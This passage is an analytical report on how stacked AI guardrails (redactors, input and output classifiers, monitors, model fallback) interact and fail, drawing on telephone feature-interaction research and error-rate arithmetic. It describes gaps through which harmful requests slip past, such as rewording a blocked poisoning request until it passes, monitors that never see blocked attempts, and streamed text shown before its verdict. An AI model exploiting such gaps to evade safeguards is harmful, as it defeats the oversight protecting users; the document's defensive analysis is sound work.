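Du Bousquet traces most of the errors to the properties, which the team had to derive from the English descriptions. One feature, Teen Line, blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team concluded that the subscriber should not pay for any call during those hours without the code. If the subscriber also had call forwarding, a call forwarded during homework hours added a charge, and the oracle reported a violation. The committee ruled this interaction invalid because it did not regard the absence of charges as a requirement of Teen Line, though a parent who bought the feature to keep the bill down might have disagreed.

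The missed interactions had a similar cause. Hanging up ends the call with most of the features, but with call waiting it may not, because someone may still be on hold. Call waiting therefore interacts with features that treat hanging up as the end of the call. The team had written no property about when a call ends, because the descriptions left this implicit. A million test cases could not reveal these interactions, since the oracle had no property to check the network's response against.

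Checking a property can also fail to reveal a conflict. Du Bousquet and Gaudoin (2005), in *Telephony feature validation against eventuality properties and interaction detection*, describe a conflict that resembles the race between automatic callback and automatic recall. Alice calls Bob while he is busy, and each of them has a feature that sets up a return call. When both lines become free, the two features start together and block each other. The tool checked that Alice's feature switched itself off when she and Bob were connected. Because they were never connected, the property was always true and the tool reported nothing.

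Alice needs her callback to succeed eventually, but no finite test can show that it never will. So Du Bousquet and Gaudoin measured how long the feature took to switch itself off, first alone and then with each of three versions of Bob's feature. Their random simulations typically ran for 100,000 steps. With one version, the system was in a livelock and the times fitted no distribution. With the other two, the times followed the same type of distribution as when Alice's feature ran alone, but with different parameters. They treat such a change as a sign of a possible interaction. Their method needs enough measurements to estimate two distributions, but it can detect a delay even when no individual call clearly breaks a rule.

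### A conflict that a priority rule concealed

Du Bousquet's team also tried two rules for combining the features. Merging the features' outputs revealed more interactions than giving one feature priority.

Suppose Alice has number display and forwards her calls to Bob, who also has number display. The contest specified that number display acts as soon as someone dials the subscriber's number. When Carol calls Alice, Carol's number appears on Alice's telephone, although the call goes to Bob. Bob's telephone rings but shows no number, because nobody dialled his number. Du Bousquet counts these as two interactions.

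If forwarding has priority, the first of them disappears because forwarding sends "no message" to the display on Alice's telephone, which replaces the output of number display. Under the merging rule, combining "no message" with Carol's number gives Carol's number, so the number appears on a telephone that is not ringing and the oracle reports a violation.

Testing with the priority rule is suitable if the real switch gives forwarding the same priority. Carol's number then won't appear on Alice's telephone, and the tool is right not to report it. But if the engineers who build the switch choose a different rule, the earlier test is little evidence of how their system will behave. An engineer who doesn't yet know how the features will be joined has good reason to try the merging rule, and to repeat the tests once someone has decided how to join them.

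### Model checking the same features

Another weakness of random testing is that finding no interaction in a million cases doesn't prove there are none. Du Bousquet's team counted how often the tests had activated each feature, to check that they had at least reached the interesting situations. She then used Lesar, a model checker that could in principle give a definite answer.

Du Bousquet chose 12 pairs from five of the features, in order of increasing size. Lesar built the model it needed for eight pairs and ran out of memory or time on the other four. Lutess had found 12 interactions in the 12 pairs. Lesar found six of these, and du Bousquet attributes the six it missed to the four pairs it could not handle. Her account is not quite consistent, because she lists call forwarding with number display among the four failures but later says Lesar found an interaction in that pair before running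 out of memory.

In the contest's diagrams, number display has only two states and the screening of incoming calls has three. Yet even the simplest pairs required Lesar to explore more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions, because the model had to cover four users and every assignment of features to them. Call forwarding, which has 16 states, was involved in three of the four failures. The fourth involved incoming call screening and call forwarding when busy. Du Bousquet tried to shrink the models by fixing which user had which feature, but she then had to check several assignments separately. Reducing the number of users to three did not resolve any of the four failures.

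When Lesar did finish, it could prove a property for every assignment of features, whereas Lutess could test only the assignments that somebody had chosen. But the team once proved a false property because their model placed too many restrictions on what users could do. They found Lutess more helpful for catching such mistakes because they could watch the simulated calls and notice that something was unrealistic. Du Bousquet concluded that testing suited the problem better than model checking, but her experience also supports using both.

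### The verdict in 2003 and the move to three features

Calder and colleagues reviewed about a decade of this work and concluded that "the problem is still unresolved and we have failed thus far". Most studies were small and checked whether a method could find conflicts that people already knew about, although the purpose of the research was to find new ones. One exception was Holzmann and Smith's use of a model checker on parts of a commercial product, Lucent's PathStar access server. Formal methods had produced roughly twice as many publications as software engineering approaches and four times as many as methods that act while calls are in progress, but Calder and colleagues still saw no clear advance in solving the problem.

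Calder and colleagues think the pessimistic answer is incomplete, though, because formal work had greatly improved researchers' understanding of the problem. It had shown that a new feature can make existing statements about the system false, as well as add new ones. For example, "A caller to a busy line hears the busy tone" is true of basic calling but stops being true when the line gets call waiting. Many logics assume that adding a statement never invalidates an earlier conclusion, so researchers needed special techniques to describe features. Writing formal descriptions had also forced engineers to state assumptions that they had previously left vague. The telephone companies were reluctant to discuss their methods, so Calder and colleagues could only assume that some of the research had been put into practice.

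They also mention that tools had found unexpected interactions in two contests. The second took place at the next workshop, FIW'00, and again had ten features in its first phase, which ran from August 1999 to January 2000. Entrants then had two weeks to analyse two more, Call Transfer and Group Ringing. The organisers planned to judge each tool by how many features it could describe and how many valid interactions it found. They announced no penalty for invalid reports, so a tool that raised many false alarms could still have scored well. Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000) report in *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* that the contest attracted several submissions.

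The organisers of the second contest also encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features. This adds a lot of work, because 12 features form 66 pairs but 220 groups of three. Researchers disagreed about whether the extra work was necessary. In some groups of three, the problem comes from just two of the features, so checking the pairs would find it. A "true" three-way interaction occurs only when all three features are present, and some researchers denied that any existed.

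Kawauchi and Ohta (2003), in *Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence and a Detection System*, applied a detection algorithm to 120 combinations drawn from 12 services and reported 82 three-way interactions in 42 of the combinations. By contrast, Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini (2017), in *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection*, proved that checking pairs is enough if each feature is a rule with a condition and a sequence of actions that change a shared state. Two such rules interact if both conditions can hold in the same state and, in that state, one rule can prevent the other from acting or the two can lead to inconsistent results.

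Their example is a metro train. One feature raises the fire alarm when it senses smoke. Another applies the emergency brake if the alarm sounds while the train is running. A third disables the emergency brake in tunnels, because a burning train should not stop there. When smoke appears in a tunnel, all three features act, but the conflict is between the two that control the brake. A program can find it by checking a state in which the alarm is on and the train is running in a tunnel.

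The proof depends on being able to start from any such state, which a tester running the system may not be able to do. If the tester installs only the two brake features and starts with the alarm off, nothing will turn it on, and the test will pass however long it runs. The tester has to switch the alarm on by hand or also install the third feature.

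## Which of these conflicts can arise between guardrails?

Telephone engineers had a shared list of known conflicts, but the evidence about guardrails is scattered across platform documentation, incident reports, users' complaints and a few papers. Much of it describes how a product behaves without mentioning whether anyone was harmed. A case below counts as documented only if a source describes the interaction itself. The events in the example stack are invented, even where some of its parts come from real products.

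| Telephone mechanism | Counterpart among guardrails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data modification | A redactor removes words that the input filter or source check needs | Constructed, but documented for text that a search adds |
| Control modification | An early block stops a later guardrail or leaves the monitor without evidence | Documented |
| Resource contention | Guardrails compete for response time or human reviewers | Constructed from documented limits |
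| Unreachable state | A self-harm filter stops a supportive answer that another policy requires | Constructed, but documented for streamed answers |
| Violated assumption | A different model writes the answers that a classifier judges | The substitution is documented, its effect on the classifier is constructed |
| Loop | The system retries a blocked request and blocks it again | Documented |
| Race | The user reads an answer before the verdict on it | Documented |

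### When a redactor removes too much

Suppose a parent writes to the health assistant: "Emma is 6 years old and has a fever. Can she have aspirin?" Doctors generally advise against aspirin for children because of a rare but dangerous reaction. The redactor replaces the name and age with labels, so the model receives a question about a person of unknown age and drafts an answer giving the usual adult dose. The source check finds that dose in the leaflet and passes the answer, and the output classifier finds nothing dangerous in it.

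No identifying detail reached the model, and the leaflet supports every claim in the answer, so the redactor and the source check each worked as specified. A careful model might have replied with a question about Emma's age, but nothing in the stack requires that. The example is invented, but the redactor is realistic, since AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists age among the details that customers can choose to mask.

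Changing the order of the guardrails replaces one problem with another. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* gives a fixed order in which the redactor runs before the "input judge", a model that assesses the request, so the judge receives the masked text. In Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, all the guardrails that can block a request run first, in parallel, and the redactor runs only if the request passes them all. An input filter on Databricks can therefore use Emma's age, but the filter is itself a language model that also receives her name, and the customer may be logging everything sent to it. Databricks says only that redaction keeps personal data from the destination model and the client. Neither order suits every request, as with screening and forwarding in telephony.

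Redaction also changes what information the monitor receives. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a design in which the application's logs and traces receive the same placeholders as the model. On AWS's Bedrock platform, the log of model calls keeps the original request even when the redactor has masked it. A monitor that reads this log gets the details it may need to recognise someone in danger, but a company that bought the redactor to keep names out of its records still has them there.

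In one incident, a guardrail caused secrets to be written to the logs. LiteLLM is a program that passes requests from applications to model providers. It keeps each request's headers, which can contain passwords or access keys, for use during the call, and it logs the result of each guardrail. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that some customers' own guardrails returned the whole request as their result instead of a short verdict. The logging code copied it without removing the headers, so anyone with access to the logs or traces could read the keys in plain text. The guardrail conflicted with the logging code, and testing the guardrail's verdicts would not have revealed the problem.

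### Guardrails given retrieved documents

The best measurements of altered input concern text that a system adds. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a request and adds them to the prompt, as the example stack does with medicine leaflets. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such passages change a guardrail's verdict.

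They tested five models as guardrails. Three were versions of Llama Guard (2, 3 and 4), Llama models fine-tuned to classify content. The other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which they turned into guardrails with a classification prompt. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and used a keyword search of English Wikipedia to find five passages for each query.

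Each input guardrail judged the query twice, once alone and once with the passages. For the output guardrails, eight language models wrote 54,179 answers to the queries with passages. Each guardrail judged the same answer alongside the plain query and again alongside the longer one. The passages were ordinary encyclopedia text, which should not make a harmful query any safer, so a reliable guardrail would give the same verdict both times. She and colleagues call a changed verdict a flip, and define

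flip rate = number of changed verdicts ÷ number of cases

| | Input guardrails | Output guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five models | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips from a right verdict to a wrong one | 72% on average | 64% of 150 that people checked |

Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate as an input guardrail, at 24%, or roughly 1,630 changed verdicts. In about 1,470 of these (90%), it passed a harmful query that it had caught without the passages. In only about 160 did it catch a harmful query that it had missed without them. As an output guardrail, it was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards. Gpt-oss-20b was second steadiest on inputs but least steady on outputs, so a guardrail's steadiness in one position is a poor guide to its steadiness in the other.

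The first passage caused most of the changes in verdict. gpt-oss-20b changed 12.4% of its verdicts on answers when given one passage and 15.5% when given eight. Passages chosen at random changed somewhat fewer verdicts than relevant ones for four of the five output guardrails, but the effect on input guardrails was mixed. A different search method reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason didn't eliminate them either, nor did telling the guardrails to ignore the passages.

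She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless queries from benchmarks that measure excessive refusal. Adding the passages changed about 14% of the input guardrails' verdicts, but only a third of these changes were for the worse, so the passages reduced false blocks overall. Encyclopedia text seems to push the input guardrails towards "safe" regardless of the query. This might be because they associate such text with safe content, or because they default to "safe" when the input gets complicated.

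This is good evidence that one component can change a guardrail's verdict by changing its input. But the component that changed the input was a search program, and each experiment involved one guardrail at a time, so nobody checked whether a second guardrail would have caught what the first one missed. The 10.9% therefore doesn't measure how often guardrails in a stack conflict. It also can't be used to estimate the effect of a redactor, which removes a few words, whereas the search added at least 5,000 characters. Removing words could have a much smaller effect, or a much larger one if one of them was Emma's age.

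### Blocks that leave gaps

Suppose a user asks the health assistant how to poison a relative, and the input filter blocks the request. He rewords it 20 times, and the last version is vague enough to pass. If the orchestration code saves only conversations that reached the model, the monitor receives one vague question instead of 21 attempts and may score it too low to trigger human review.

One documented gap is in Databricks's "inference table", which records the requests that reached the destination model and the responses to them. The table omits requests that an input guardrail blocked, but includes requests whose answers were blocked. A separate usage record shows that a blocked request occurred, and customers who have turned on logging for the guardrail's own model can find the text there. But a monitor that reads only the inference table would miss the user's first 20 attempts. On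 Bedrock, by contrast, blocked content can appear as plain text in the invocation logs. AWS's *Create your guardrail* says that customers who don't want this can turn the logs off, but a monitor that depends on those logs would then have nothing to read.

An early block can also hide the more serious of two problems. Writer, a company that sells software for building AI agents, offers a guardrail that stops personal and financial data. According to Writer's documentation, when this guardrail blocks a request, guardrails later in the order do not run. If a hypothetical message contained both a credit card number and a question about poisoning, the error would give only the card number as the reason. Writer suggests that applications ask users to remove sensitive data and try again. The record of the blocked request would show only that the user had included a card number, because a poisoning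 filter later in the order would not have run.

Configuring one guardrail can switch off another before any request arrives. Fiddler supplies one check for personal data and another for secrets such as passwords. If an administrator changes the settings of one check without listing the other, the other stops running. Fiddler's documentation warns about this and advises listing both. An administrator who raised the threshold of the personal-data check and tested only that check would find it working and would not learn that the secrets check had stopped.

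A similar gap can occur when several agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools, work on one task in turn. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a developer tests a medicines agent with its own input filter and later places a receptionist agent in front of it, the filter stops running even though nobody has removed it.

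### Competition for time and people

Call waiting and three-way calling competed for one bridge. Guardrails seldom need the same equipment, but they all use some of the time the user is willing to wait. Databricks allows each guardrail call up to 30 seconds, in two attempts of 15 seconds. Up to three blocking guardrails can run in parallel before the model answers, followed by a redactor, and the same number can run after it answers. If one blocking guardrail and the redactor each took the full 30 seconds in both phases, the guardrails would add two minutes to the model's own time.

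Guardrails compete more directly when they share a model. Databricks recommends using one model endpoint for all guardrails of the same type across a customer's applications, because this collects their records in one place. Suppose the health assistant shares such an endpoint with a shopping assistant, and traffic to the shopping assistant rises so much during a holiday sale that the endpoint starts to reject calls. Unless the customer has configured a backup model, the health assistant's guardrail fails and Databricks blocks the request.

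By contrast, if a guardrail fails to run in the library that OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes, the program continues as though the check had found nothing wrong, unless the developer selects a stricter mode. An overload that causes false blocks on one platform could cause misses on the other. Both companies document what happens after a failure, but the sale and the overloaded endpoint are invented examples.

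Human reviewers are harder to add than computing capacity. Suppose the health company's reviewers can read 100 conversations a day and the monitor sends them 70. The company then has them also check answers that only just pass the source check, which adds 60 a day. The queue grows by 30 a day and holds 300 conversations after ten days. If the reviewers take them in order, a conversation that suggests a suicide risk then waits three days, even though the monitor's scores are as good as before. This example is also invented, but a company could easily cause the problem without noticing, because a test of either guardrail's accuracy would not include the queue.

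### The supportive answer that nobody receives

A user tells the health assistant that she feels hopeless and has thought about taking all her warfarin at once. The company's policy on distressed users requires a supportive answer with a crisis line number. But the input filter is supposed to stop requests for help with self-harm, and her message resembles the examples it was trained on. The filter scores the message 0.82, above the threshold of 0.70, so the orchestration code sends a standard refusal. The model never receives her message, though it could have written the required answer.

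Raising the input filter's threshold might not be enough to get the answer to the user. A supportive draft could mention overdose and suicide, so the output classifier might block it as dangerous medical advice.

This case is hypothetical, and a well-trained classifier would distinguish a plea for help from a request for instructions. But real products do filter both users' prompts and the model's answers. The default safety policies of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, cover self-harm in both. When content exceeds the severity threshold, the service returns an error that gives the category. That error would be a bad reply to someone in distress if an application passed it on unchanged, but the filter's existence doesn't show that it blocks supportive answers.

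Databricks documents a simpler unreachable state. Its platform can stream an answer, sending the text piece by piece as the model writes it, and it can check finished answers with output guardrails, but it cannot do both on one endpoint. A customer who requests a streamed answer from an endpoint with output guardrails gets an error message with instructions to turn off one or the other. Requests for several alternative answers fail in the same way on the interfaces that offer them. Databricks evidently prefers an obvious error to an unchecked answer, so the restriction is closer to Zave's deliberate priority rule than to an oversight.

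### Substitute models and repeated blocks

When a classifier blocks a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models, another model takes over, and which one depends on the subject of the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays with that model unless the user switches back.

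A company that builds on Fable may have chosen the threshold of its own output classifier by testing it on Fable's answers. After a switch, the classifier has to judge another model's answers, which may be phrased differently. Whether this makes it less accurate is unknown, but results from She and colleagues give some reason to check. Their flip rates varied considerably depending on which model had written the answers. Answers from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 and the most in gpt-oss-20b. Flip rates measure sensitivity to added passages, not accuracy, so these results are only indirect evidence that accuracy could fall.

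Switching models also changes the safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, while Opus 5 has safeguards closer to those on the older Opus 4.8. A tester who has learned which requests Fable blocks therefore knows little about what happens after the switch.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that statistics based on the model they requested will be wrong whenever a substitute answers. A monitor that compares harmful answers by model could then attribute Opus's answers to Fable.

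Retrying a blocked request, which Bricken and colleagues list among common mistakes, can produce a loop. The refused text is still in the conversation, so sending the conversation to the same model again triggers the classifier again. A user who switches back to Fable by hand can also trigger it again, and Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first. A single guardrail is enough to cause this loop if a program or person keeps retrying.

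Two guardrails can also keep a program in a loop, as the two copies of Call ASAP did. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol is safe, and the orchestration code requests a new draft from the model whenever a guardrail rejects one. The first draft gives the amount that damages the liver, and the output classifier blocks it. The next draft says only that paracetamol is harmful "in some amounts", and the source check rejects it because no passage it finds supports such a vague claim. The model then restores the figure, and the output classifier blocks the answer again. Each rejection is defensible. This example is hypothetical, and the loop continues only if the model fails to find a third wording that satisfies both guardrails.

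Protection against loops can itself cause an interaction, as it did when a telephone switch allowed only one query per call. A guardrail on Databricks uses a language model, and the endpoint serving that model may have its own guardrails. Databricks skips those guardrails when a guardrail calls the model, because they could call further models with guardrails and the chain might never end. An administrator who put a redactor on that endpoint therefore cannot rely on it for these calls. Databricks warns about this in its documentation.

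### Answers that appear before their verdicts

Users like streamed answers because they can start reading at once, but a guardrail can't check text it hasn't received. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the platform holds back each piece until the guardrail has scanned it. In the asynchronous mode, the platform sends each piece immediately while the scan runs in the background. If the guardrail finds something inappropriate, it blocks the pieces that follow, but the user may already have read the part that triggered the block.

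In the example stack, an answer might open with a dangerous dose and continue with three paragraphs of warnings. In asynchronous mode, the output classifier could block the warnings but leave the dose on the screen. This answer is hypothetical, but AWS documents that the mode displays text before the checks on it finish. AWS also documents that masking personal data does not work in this mode, so a developer who turned it on to make the assistant faster would lose the redactor's protection on answers.

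Other products handle the race between text and verdict differently. Writer's guardrails on answers collect the whole text and check it before the user receives any of it. The gateway policy that MuleSoft documents checks ordinary answers but lets streamed ones through unchanged and without a verdict. On Fable, a classifier can interrupt an answer halfway. Bricken and colleagues explain that with automatic fallback, the text already sent stays in place and the substitute model continues from there. The user may therefore receive one answer written by two models, beginning with the text that led to the block.

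A race can also occur between an input guardrail and the agent itself. OpenAI lets developers run the two in parallel to save time, but recommends making the agent wait when starting it early would be too costly or risky. If the guardrail rejects a request late, a chatbot may only have wasted some computation, but an agent that can cancel prescriptions might already have cancelled one.

### Layers with different owners

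One company owns all five guardrails in the example stack, so its engineers can at least read every setting. But a real request may pass through guardrails belonging to the model's developer, the cloud platform that runs the model, and the deployer (the company that builds the application). Writer, for instance, encourages customers to combine its data guardrail with guardrails from AWS or Azure.

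The GitHub bug report *bug* (Rohit036, 2025) describes the clearest documented conflict between two guardrails with different owners. Rohit036 was using NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, to check users' messages. The toolkit inserted each message into a prompt that listed kinds of inappropriate content and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to reply only "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". GPT-4o was running on Azure, whose own input filter classified the checking prompt as a jailbreak and returned an error, so the deployer's guardrail got no verdict.

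The report doesn't include the message that triggered Azure's filter. If the message was an attempted jailbreak, Azure was right to stop it, and the deployer only had to treat the error as a block. But the filter may have reacted to the checking instructions, in which case one guardrail was disabling another on harmless requests. A maintainer of the toolkit marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one.

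The deployer can't simply remove the other layer. Microsoft lets all its customers adjust the severity thresholds of Azure's filters, but they need approval to turn the filters off, even partly. Turning them off may not help. Yoshioka (2025) reported in *Azure OpenAI* that certain short words in a prompt still led to a refusal after all the content filters were off, while slightly different words did not. The model's safety training is a likely explanation, though a deployer can't easily tell a trained refusal from a block by a guardrail. The deployer may also not know whom to ask. In *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, a developer posted on OpenAI's forum about Azure's jailbreak filter stopping requests from a retrieval system, and someone replied that OpenAI couldn't help with Azure services.

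Guardrails with different owners may also check different text. Databricks sends its guardrails only the latest message, without the earlier conversation or any tool results. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a deployer runs a Fable model behind a gateway like Databricks's, a harmless question could pass the gateway's input filter and then trigger Anthropic's classifier because a search had added a toxicology paper. The deployer's logs would show a safe verdict followed by a block, with nothing in the question to explain it. This example is hypothetical, but Anthropic does warn that text the user didn't type can cause a block.

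Updates also reach platforms at different times. Anthropic released its revised biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform on August 6, 2026, with Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow. When Fable 5 came out in June, those three platforms also lacked the automatic fallback that Anthropic's own interface offered to developers. A deployer could therefore test a stack on one platform, move it to another without changing the guardrails it controls, and get refusals where a substitute model had answered before.

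The owners of two guardrails may want different things. Suppose a poison-information service for hospitals builds on Fable. The service's policy is to answer every toxicology question fully, but Anthropic's is to redirect many of them because the same knowledge could help an attacker. Both guardrails can work as their owners intended and someone will still be dissatisfied, as with number display and number blocking.

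### Wanted interactions

Some of these mechanisms are also useful. A redactor that puts placeholders in the logs can deprive a monitor of details, but it also limits what a thief could learn from the logs. An early block prevents later guardrails from running, which saves time and money when the request is plainly harmful. The passages that led input guardrails to miss harmful queries also corrected many of their false blocks on harmless ones.

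Companies stack guardrails mainly because one may catch what another misses. One guardrail can do this without changing another's verdict, so it's an interaction only in a loose sense, but it changes what reaches the user. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much guardrails can add to other filters. It tested four filters that developers use to clean training data, and ran three guardrail models on 257,210 sentences that had passed all four. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of these sentences as unsafe, or about 1.5% to 4.2%.

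Much of this came from a difference in purpose. About two-thirds of Llama Guard's verdicts on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters was built to detect. The guardrails also disagreed with one another. The audit measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard scored only 0.34 with the guardrail MD-Judge and 0.30 with another, Qwen3Guard.

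Guardrails that disagree this much could catch each other's misses. They could also add false blocks, because a guardrail that labels a sentence "unsafe" when every filter passed it may be wrong.

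## What happens to error rates when guardrails are stacked?

The formal definition of an interaction assumes that each component meets its specification when it runs alone. A real input filter can't do this, because it will miss some requests for help with poisoning even when it is the only guardrail.

A guardrail can only guarantee error rates. The input filter, for example, might be guaranteed to miss at most 10% of the harmful requests it receives and block at most 1% of the acceptable ones. Both rates depend on what people send. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven classifiers so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from one collection of real chatbot conversations. With the same thresholds, they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the harmless prompts from another collection.

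The miss rate also depends on whether referring an action to a human counts as catching it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested guardrails that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as delete a database. One of them, a language model acting as a judge, referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if nobody is there to review them.

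### When any guardrail can block

Many stacks have a simple composition rule: a request gets through only if every guardrail passes it. One mistake is then enough to stop a harmless request, while a harmful request gets through only if all the guardrails miss it. Let fᵢ be the false-block rate of guardrail i and mᵢ its miss rate, and let F and M be the rates for the whole stack. If the guardrails make their errors independently,

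F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

M = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

If five guardrails each falsely block 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they would block 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Without independence, the combined rate can be anywhere from the largest single rate to the sum of the rates. Here it is 1% if all five block the same harmless requests and 5% if no two block the same one. The health assistant also has five guardrails, but only three can block a request, because its redactor only changes text and its monitor acts after the user has read the answer. At 1% each, its range is 1% to 3%.

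The product for M is only as accurate as the miss rates in it. A check of answers against medicine leaflets may miss every request about poisoning, so for those requests it multiplies M by 1 and adds no protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore calculates the product separately for each class of request. It also warns that two classifiers can fail on the same language. If neither can process transliterated Telugu, an Indian language, their miss rates for English can't be used to estimate what they let through in India.

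For two guardrails, a correlation ρ measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss, and 1 if they miss exactly the same requests. The combined rate is

M = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

False blocks have their own correlation, which enters with the opposite sign:

F = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

For two guardrails that each miss 10% of harmful requests and falsely block 1% of harmless ones, the formulas give the following.

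| Correlation | Both miss | At least one falsely blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A company would like its guardrails' misses to be as unrelated as possible and their false blocks to coincide. It may not get both, because guardrails that work differently are likely to differ in both their misses and their false blocks. If two guardrails have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses, ρ, cannot reach 1. For example, if one misses 10% and the other misses 50%, ρ can be at most 0.33, and at that value the second catches nothing that the first misses.

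The same arithmetic applies when doctors repeat a test and act on any positive result. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a stool test that detected 90% of bowel cancers. A repeat would raise this to 99.0% if the results were independent and to 94.5% at a correlation of 0.5, matching the 1% and 5.5% miss rates in the table. In patients who actually had the test twice, the first test missed one cancer out of ten, and the second missed the same one. Ten cancers are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, but assuming independence would clearly have been optimistic. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers often assume independence anyway, partly because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

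### Do guardrails miss the same requests?

Yang tested five guardrails on 560 dangerous actions. Four were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the actions when referrals to a human counted as catches. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. They did so in 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

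A judge from another company did not help much. Yang ran a DeepSeek model on most of the same actions, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' to a similar degree. The rules missed 52.9% on a collection of cloud and infrastructure actions that they were not written for. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but had too little data to establish independence. The tests also did not include an attacker trying to get past the rules.

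Two guardrails can miss the same requests even if they have no flaw in common. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are easy and neither guardrail misses any of them. The other 20% are hard, and each guardrail independently misses half of them. Each guardrail then misses 10% of all harmful requests. Both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 5% of the total, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all requests. The two Claude judges had about the same result. Yang estimated that between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap came from hard cases, depending on the measure of difficulty and the definition of a miss.

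Because of this overlap, improving one guardrail may leave the stack no better. When Yang added rules for cloud software, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (now counting referrals as misses in both figures). But a stack of the rules and any three judges still let through the same actions, because the judges already caught what the new rules caught.

Adding a guardrail also causes more false blocks, and a company willing to accept those could instead set a stricter threshold on the guardrail it already has. Karne compared the two options on 344 harmful requests that the model had answered in at least one wording. The best single classifier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. The best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard alone was set to flag 1.8%, it missed 116, so only 8 of the pair's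 45 extra catches came from adding the second classifier. Karne also limited each of the 21 possible pairs to flagging 1% of harmless prompts in total. At that limit, no pair that blocked a prompt when either classifier flagged it did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

### Agreement between guardrails

To measure joint misses, a company needs requests that someone has labelled as harmful. Agreement is easier to measure because it needs only the guardrails' verdicts. The audit in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* used Cohen's kappa, which is

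κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. The audit's two human annotators decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences from a training set and agreed on 85%. But two people who each kept five sentences in six at random would agree on about 72%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.46, which is much less impressive than 85%.

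Across all 308,308 sentences in the audit, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other (kappa 0.604) much more than either did with Llama Guard (0.340 and 0.301). A plain list of sexual words, which developers use to clean training data, agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard more than Llama Guard did (about 0.50 for each). Llama Guard's emphasis on privacy and intellectual property comes from Meta's usage policy, so the guardrails may differ in what they are meant to stop as well as in how they classify individual sentences.

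Low agreement between guardrails does not show that stacking them will work well, because kappa cannot replace ρ in the formula for M. Kappa covers every sentence, harmful or not, whereas ρ concerns only misses among the harmful ones. Two perfect guardrails would have a kappa of 1 and miss nothing. Two others could often disagree about harmless sentences and still miss the same harmful ones.

The limits on F are more useful here. Among the sentences that every training filter had passed, the three guardrails' flag rates ran from 1.5% to 4.2%, so a stack that blocked any sentence flagged by at least one guardrail would block between 4.2% and 9.9% of them. Many of these could be false blocks, since the annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences in their own sample. However, that sample included extra disputed cases, and the annotators were judging web text for a training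 set, not requests to a chatbot.

All three guardrails also flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. If many of those flags are mistakes, their overlap reduces the total number of false blocks from the stack but concentrates them on the same users.

### Fewer correct alarms from an unchanged classifier

A guardrail late in the stack receives only the requests that earlier ones have passed. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. The company then places an independent filter with the same error rates in front of the classifier.

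| | Classifier alone | Classifier behind the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests received | 100 | 10 |
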